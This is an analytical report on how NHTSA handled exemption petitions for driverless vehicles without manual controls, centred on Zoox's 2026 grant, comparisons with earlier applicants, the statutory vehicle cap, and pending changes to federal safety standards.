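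HOLON asked NHTSA to exempt a bus that was not yet in regular production. NHTSA's *HOLON U.S. Inc.--Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption* (2024) mentions digital renderings of the bus, and the agency had to guess how many HOLON meant to build. NHTSA took comments until January 2025. It reopened the comment period at the end of September, as PRIA's *HOLON's Robot Car Seeks Safety Rule Skip* noted. No decision was public by early December 2026, more than 27 months after HOLON applied.

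Robomart's request resembles Nuro's. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, describes Robomart's product as a driverless low-speed delivery vehicle, so it needs relief only from parts of No. 500. On the day NHTSA announced the Zoox grant, it said it was still evaluating Robomart's application and would ask for comments afterwards. If the vehicle carries only goods, the agency can reuse much of its reasoning about Nuro, and there is little reason for Robomart to wait as long as HOLON has.

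### How long the applicants waited

The times below are rounded. For withdrawn petitions, the second period ends when the applicant withdrew, and for the Origin it ends when GM halted the vehicle.

| Application | From filing to request for comments | From request for comments to the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM, 2018 | 14 months | 19 months, withdrawn | 33 months |
| Nuro | 5 months | 11 months, granted | 16 months |
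| Ford | 12 months | 7 months, withdrawn | 19 months |
| GM, Cruise Origin | 5 months | 24 months, no decision | 29 months |
| HOLON | 2 months | 25 months so far | 27 months so far |
| Zoox | 6½ months | 4½ months, granted | 11 months |

Zoox got the fastest decision of the group, even though its case was harder than Nuro's. NHTSA took less time to ask for comments on the Origin, the R2X and the HOLON bus, so Zoox saved time only after that step.

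One cause is that NHTSA published GM's Origin petition for comment before it had formed a view on whether the information was adequate. GM's further answers arrived six months after the comment period closed. With Zoox, NHTSA collected the company's answers before asking for comments, as it had promised (NHTSA, 2025), and it is doing the same with Robomart's application.

A streamlined process alone does not guarantee a quick decision. During the first Trump administration, when Heidi King was deputy administrator, NHTSA had also issued a rule to streamline petitions. Ford and GM filed under that rule and still waited more than 18 months without a decision.

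### What set Zoox apart

Amazon's wealth is the weakest of the likely explanations for why Zoox was first. GM and Ford could also afford to wait, and Nuro, a startup, waited longer than Zoox did. Commitment mattered more than wealth. GM and Ford each left the business after concluding that robotaxis would take too much money and time, so NHTSA could not help them. Amazon's patience kept Zoox in the running, but it was not a reason for NHTSA to grant an exemption.

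The change of administration explains more of the pattern, though not all of it. Both grants came under President Trump, and the Biden administration granted no Part 555 exemption to a self-driving vehicle in four years. But GM's first petition was pending at NHTSA for most of Trump's first term, and HOLON has waited through nearly two years of his second.

NHTSA has reduced how much it tries to settle before granting an exemption. In its 2022 notices on the GM and Ford requests, the agency asked the public whether the companies should have to report on energy use, wheelchair access, service to poorer neighborhoods and the workers their vehicles might displace. These are legitimate parts of the public interest, but each gave the agency another question to resolve. The notices also raised the idea of limits on speed, weather and roads that NHTSA could relax as a vehicle showed it could perform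 well. The agency did not adopt that approach for exemptions until 2025. One stated purpose of NHTSA's *Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* is now "a quicker assessment of the threshold question" of whether to grant an exemption at all.

Zoox's vehicle was also already in use. *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk, 2026) reports that more than half a million people had ridden with Zoox by the day of the grant. NHTSA had been receiving monthly reports on the same model that Zoox wanted to deploy. Nuro's R1 had likewise served customers before the agency approved the R2X. GM, Ford and HOLON sought approval for vehicles that the public had not yet used. This pattern suggests that a service record helps, but six applications are too few to prove it.

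This advantage also came from the policy change. GM could test the Origin on public roads under the 2015 law for established carmakers, but could not carry the public in it. NHTSA's demonstration program was still closed to American-built vehicles, although the agency later acknowledged in its letter to Zoox that the statute never contained that restriction. NHTSA could therefore have offered Cruise the same opportunity in 2022 without action by Congress.

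It is harder to judge whether Zoox wrote a better application, because much of it is confidential. The application was certainly better informed, because the 2024 inspection had shown Zoox what to ask for and familiarized the agency with the design. No other applicant had been through a comparable process. Zoox's failed self-certification probably shortened the review that followed.

The short review also reduced the chance that a serious crash would disrupt Zoox's application. Zoox's robotaxis had collisions and recalls before and during the process, but nothing comparable to Cruise's crash happened before NHTSA decided. Cruise had been waiting 19 months for a decision when its crash happened.

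## What the approval changes for competitors and later applicants

On 31 July 2026, the day Zoox's exemption took effect, the libertarian magazine Reason published Tosin Akintola's article *The Trump Administration Just Named a Front-Runner in the Robotaxi Race*. Akintola wrote that Zoox, as the only driverless-car company with a commercial exemption, had "all the advantages of incumbency". Akintola warned that this could enable regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, and noted that NHTSA's oversight was meant to "evolve as Zoox's technology advances."

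Zoox was the only company with such an exemption for carrying passengers, although Nuro had received one for a delivery vehicle in 2020. Akintola argues that Zoox has a head start in selling rides and will have more influence over the rules than its rivals. The evidence for the head start is weak. The claim about influence is stronger, although the quotation about evolving oversight does not support it.

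### How many rides 5,000 vehicles could provide

The cap of 2,500 vehicles a year does not yet limit Zoox. The company had 105 robotaxis when it received the exemption, whose first year ends on 31 July 2027. To fill that year's allowance, Zoox would have to build about 70 vehicles a week from early December 2026. Its factory can scale up to 100 a week, but Zoox has not shown that it can sustain close to that rate.

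The limit applies to each 12-month period, so Zoox apparently cannot carry any unused allowance into the second year. If it deploys 1,000 vehicles in the first year, it can reach at most 3,500 by the end of the second. It can reach the maximum of 5,000 only by deploying the full number allowed in both years.

The number of rides a fleet provides in a week is

R = 7Nr

where N is the number of vehicles and r is the average number of rides each one gives per day, counting vehicles that are charging or under repair. Waymo's figures give a reasonable value for r. Its cars gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, and between 50 and 60 percent of its roughly 4,000 vehicles were probably there, which works out at 21 to 26 rides per vehicle per day.

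Zoox's own announcements suggest a similar rate. Its total grew by about 650,000 riders between March and early August 2026, or 40 to 50 riders a day for each of 105 robotaxis. If the average ride carried two people, each robotaxi gave 20 to 25 rides a day. Those rides were free, however, and fares will put some people off.

| Fleet | Rides a week at 10 per vehicle per day | At 20 | At 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
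| 105 vehicles (Zoox at the time of the grant) | 7,350 | 14,700 | 22,050 |
| 2,500 vehicles (one full year's allowance) | 175,000 | 350,000 | 525,000 |
| 5,000 vehicles (two full years' allowance) | 350,000 | 700,000 | 1,050,000 |

At 20 rides per vehicle a day, 5,000 Zoox vehicles would provide about as many rides as Waymo does now. Waymo plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, which could provide 2.8 million rides a week at the same rate. Zoox's fleet of 105 would provide about 2 percent as many rides as Waymo does now, and only the rides in Las Vegas would bring in fares.

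The cap would start to limit Zoox's fleet if the company's factory met its target. If Zoox began deploying 100 vehicles a week in January 2027, it would reach the first year's limit in June and have to wait until August to add more. It would finish 2027 with about 4,700 vehicles, less than a quarter of Waymo's planned fleet. Tesla has no cap as long as its certification of the Cybercab stands.

Akintola wrote before either Zoox or Tesla had charged for a ride in a car without manual controls, so the article could not account for the Cybercab's rapid expansion. By December, Zoox had fewer paid rides than Waymo and fewer vehicles without a steering wheel than Tesla. The commercial advantage the exemption gave Zoox was firmer legal permission than Tesla had.

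### Did NHTSA write the rules around Zoox?

The quotation about rules that evolve with Zoox's technology comes from NHTSA's 30 July announcement, where it describes the oversight of Zoox's exemption and refers to the company's Operational Authorization. NHTSA similarly wrote in the notice granting the exemption that these authorizations may expand as Zoox's automated driving system matures. NHTSA did not say in either passage that the standards for other companies will follow Zoox's progress.

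Other applicants can get the same flexible treatment. On 13 June 2025, more than two months before Zoox applied, NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, announced changes to the Part 555 process. TTNews reported that he expected the agency to decide most requests "within months rather than years". It described this as a way past one of the biggest hurdles for Tesla's Cybercab, but Tesla never used the process.

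Besides introducing Operational Authorizations, NHTSA published its *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* to cut the long exchanges with applicants that had slowed earlier reviews. The guidance lists what a good application contains, and any applicant can use it. NHTSA says it will discuss proposed conditions with each applicant before granting an exemption.

So far, Zoox is the only company that has received a driverless-vehicle exemption under the new process. HOLON applied a year before Zoox and was still waiting in December. The guidance shows that rivals can also apply, but they cannot yet be confident of an answer in eleven months.

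The interim final rule of July 2026 also applies to all applicants. It lets an exemption cover vehicles already built, which NHTSA had previously ruled out so that a company could not build illegal vehicles and have them excused afterwards. NHTSA's administrator now decides which vehicles an exemption covers.

Zoox was probably the first to benefit, because it planned to start charging ten days after the exemption took effect, with vehicles it must have mostly built already. A later applicant can also build a fleet while it waits for a decision. It would still need another permission, such as a demonstration exemption, to drive the vehicles on public roads in the meantime, and if NHTSA refuses, it could be left with a fleet it cannot use commercially. A company with Amazon's money can take that risk more easily than a startup.

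The rule took effect without prior public comment. NHTSA accepted comments afterwards and extended the deadline to 30 September at the request of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group. The agency plans to respond to the comments in a final rule.

A better argument for Akintola's worry is that Zoox's experience will shape what NHTSA asks of other companies. Baker Donelson expects later exemptions to bring similar oversight and advises manufacturers to prepare for it now. NHTSA also intends to use Zoox's data to help develop a national standard. Any conditions that happen to suit Zoox, such as constant access to remote assistants, could become normal before another company can propose an alternative.

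But NHTSA has many other sources of information. Under an industry-wide order, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and the end of 2025. Its administrator spoke with the chief executives of Aurora, Waymo and Zoox at a public meeting in March 2026. Waymo has also driven much farther than Zoox without a human driver, so it has more evidence to offer.

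Some critics think NHTSA is favoring Tesla. *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026) made that accusation about an October proposal on vehicle lighting. The article's summary describes Tesla as the only company with a car without a steering wheel, but Zoox has one too. Brad Anderson noted in Carscoops' *The Feds Might Let Robotaxis Skip The Steering Wheel* that Elon Musk had contributed hundreds of millions of dollars to Donald Trump's campaign, but said there was no word on whether Musk had influenced NHTSA's rule changes.

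NHTSA has made exemptions easier to apply for and is changing the standards so that Zoox's competitors may not need them. This suggests that Zoox has not captured the agency, because a company that had would presumably want exemptions to remain necessary and difficult to get.

### What a later applicant can copy

The public parts of Zoox's file and the 14-page grant notice show later applicants how they can organize their case. The guidance also confirms that a company can use the overall safety ground even if it keeps its vehicles and sells only rides.

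| Part of the application | What a later applicant can reuse | What it must show for its own vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | NHTSA's reading of "sale" to include paid rides | Overall safety at least equal to that of a compliant vehicle |
| Missing equipment | The reasons why software does not need a mirror, wiper or pedal | How its sensors and brakes perform, with test results |
| Driving software | The list of subjects NHTSA considers useful | Past miles, injuries, deaths and recent property damage |
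| Operations | Zoox's public emergency guides and conditions as models | Routes, speeds, weather limits and remote staffing |
| Public interest | General arguments about safety and access | Why this particular deployment would benefit the public |

The engineering evidence is the expensive part of an application, and Zoox kept most of it confidential. The guidance suggests that applicants state the hardest braking their ADS can command and the shortest distance in which it can stop from top speed. It also suggests describing the backup brakes, the sensors' blind spots, and how many vehicles each remote assistant handles. Even if Zoox's numbers were public, they would not help another company, because they describe a different vehicle.

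Much of the information about the automated driving system (ADS) is optional, but an applicant that leaves it out risks the follow-up questions that slowed earlier cases. Under the guidance, applicants should also disclose every earlier incident that caused an injury or death. This favors companies that have already driven many miles without serious incidents, and Waymo would have a stronger record to submit than Zoox did. A new company would need to build up mileage first, perhaps under a demonstration exemption or in converted cars.

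Anyone, including a competitor or a union, may petition NHTSA to modify or end a company's exemption. The agency can do so if the exemption no longer serves the public interest or if the company obtained it with misleading information.

### Changing the standards for everyone

NHTSA had proposed changes to six standards by early December 2026, but none was final. 凤凰网's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026) reported on 3 December that Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, had told a workshop that engineers and lawyers were working on the final versions. He hoped to issue them soon but gave no date.

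| Standard | Change for cars without manual controls | Stage in early December 2026 | Part of Zoox's exemption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 102, transmission | No display of the shift position | Proposed 16 March | No |
| Nos. 103 and 104, defrosters and wipers | Neither standard would apply | Proposed 16 March | Yes |
| No. 110, tire placard | Placard goes on the left when there is no driver's side | Proposed 1 April | No |
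| No. 135, brakes | No pedal, but the same stopping performance | Proposed 26 June | Yes |
| No. 108, lamps | ADS may control turn signals and hazard lights; cyan lamps optional | Announced 23 October | Yes |
| Nos. 101 and 126, controls and stability | Not yet published | Planned | No |
| No. 111, mirrors and rear display | Not yet published | Planned | Yes |
| Nos. 201 and 208, visors and warning labels | Not yet published | Planned | Yes |
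| No. 205, glazing | None announced | Not on NHTSA's list | Yes |

The cyan lamps would show other road users that the car is driving itself. Police officers and pedestrians might find this useful, but manufacturers could leave the lamps off.

The public has had time to comment on both of the more complicated proposals. NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for comments on brakes to 26 August after the law firm Varnum asked for another month. Comments on lamps were due by 25 November, according to PRIA's *NHTSA Revives Rules for Car Bulb Size Reporting*. The agency would have had to work very quickly to finish the lighting rule by early December.

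Some of the other changes could come sooner. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the March proposals are far shorter than the 2022 rule on occupant protection, which ran to more than 15,000 words. The law firm thinks this may be because NHTSA wants to finish quickly. NHTSA did publish 14 final rules on a single day, 3 June 2026, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), but those rules removed obsolete text from its regulations, which is easier than deciding what should replace a mirror.

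The 2022 rule dealt with the steering wheel, and the remaining obstacles are pedals, mirrors and other equipment that a driver would use. News coverage in the summer of 2026 still made the wheel sound like the next obstacle. Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026) reported that Morrison would "absolutely" consider ending the requirement for one, and Axios' *Trump speeds rewrite of auto safety rules for the driverless era* (2026) described steering wheels as "still required for now".

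### How the new rules would affect each company

NHTSA says that once all the changes to its safety standards are complete, "individual vehicle exemptions may no longer be necessary." Zoox's current vehicle may still need one. The agency has proposed changes to four of the eight standards in the exemption and announced plans to change three more, but it has announced none for the eighth, No. 205, which covers window glass. Zoox might therefore have to fit different windshield glass before it could certify the vehicle without an exemption, though that should be much easier than adding a brake pedal.

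The timing depends most on the mirror standard, No. 111. Zoox's robotaxi and the Cybercab both lack mirrors, so final rules on brakes and wipers alone would not make either compliant. As of early December, NHTSA had not proposed its change to No. 111, and it must take comments on a proposal before finishing the rule. A company that wants to sell rides in a car without mirrors in the first half of 2027 can't count on the new standards being ready.

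The rule changes will help Zoox but end its legal advantage over everyone else. Once they are ready, Zoox will be able to build certified vehicles without a cap, which it will need to reach its goal of 10,000 a year. But Tesla's Austin factory could build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, and Waymo could order its Ojai without a steering wheel. New entrants would save the months that an application takes.

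The exemption could become a burden on Zoox's older vehicles. Zoox can build exempted vehicles until 31 July 2028 and keep them on the road after that, but the terms of the grant apply to them for as long as they last, even if the federal standards change. Unless NHTSA relaxes those terms, a Zoox robotaxi built in 2027 could still have to avoid roads with posted limits above 45 mph while a competitor's newer, certified vehicle can use them.

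Zoox has some protection if the rule changes take longer than expected. If it files a proper renewal application by 1 June 2028, 60 days before the building period ends, the exemption continues until NHTSA decides, so a slow review would not force the company to stop production.

Tesla has the most to gain from a quick result, because the changes would let it certify new Cybercabs without relying on the disputed argument that rules about pedals and mirrors do not apply to them. Carscoops reported that Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board, acknowledged in 2025 that the company would fit a steering wheel and pedals if it had to. Tesla has kept expanding under its own certification, and 凤凰网 reported that it planned to start Cybercab service in Miami on 10 December, its first outside Texas. Each month the audit remains open without a finding reduces the practical value of the permission Zoox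 waited for.

### Raising the cap

Congress could help Zoox and its rivals by raising the 2,500-vehicle limit, which NHTSA cannot change because it is in the statute. In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised the limit in stages to 100,000 vehicles a year, but the Senate never passed it. In 2026 the wider effort in Congress to update the law for driverless vehicles also appeared to have stalled, according to Baker Donelson.

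A higher cap would make exemptions more attractive to large manufacturers. Even a cap of 25,000 vehicles a year would cover only about ten weeks of Cybercab production at Tesla's stated capacity, but it would be two and a half times what Zoox hopes to build in a year. Zoox could grow under such a law without waiting for NHTSA to finish the standards, though it would still have to accept the agency's conditions on its operations.

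### A standard for the driving itself

The changes to the existing standards remove equipment requirements but don't add a test of how well the system drives. In July 2026 NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million partnership with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, a trade association, to speed up work on performance standards for automated driving systems. The project, called A2SCEND, will bring experts together to collect data. NHTSA told Reason that it would provide the funding and the experts would make recommendations.

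NHTSA plans to test how vehicles handle realistic traffic scenarios, positioning other vehicles and pedestrians as needed. According to 凤凰网, it has already tried intersection scenarios at its own site with several developers, which it has not named. To meet the legal requirement of objectivity, the agency will have to define each scenario precisely.

Three years from the announcement is July 2029, six months after the date by which Morrison hopes to have the first standards. NHTSA will have to use early results or miss his target. It could also draw on a United Nations regulation for automated driving that the United States voted for on 24 June 2026, although the vote did not create a US safety standard. The draft regulation that NHTSA took comments on relied heavily on a manufacturer's safety case, safety management and monitoring of vehicles after deployment. A safety case would be hard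 to turn into the kind of pass-or-fail test that American law requires.

Akintola's concern about influence deserves the most attention in this project. NHTSA promises "technology neutral" standards, and it can test whether a car yields to a pedestrian in the same way for cameras and lidar. Choosing neutral scenarios is harder. A test in fog or sun glare would probably be hardest for Tesla, which uses only cameras, while a test at freeway speed would cover driving that Zoox's authorization does not allow. The companies that help NHTSA develop the scenarios will also learn early what their vehicles have to do. Publishing their names and the scenarios they tried would let competitors object before the agency settles on a test.
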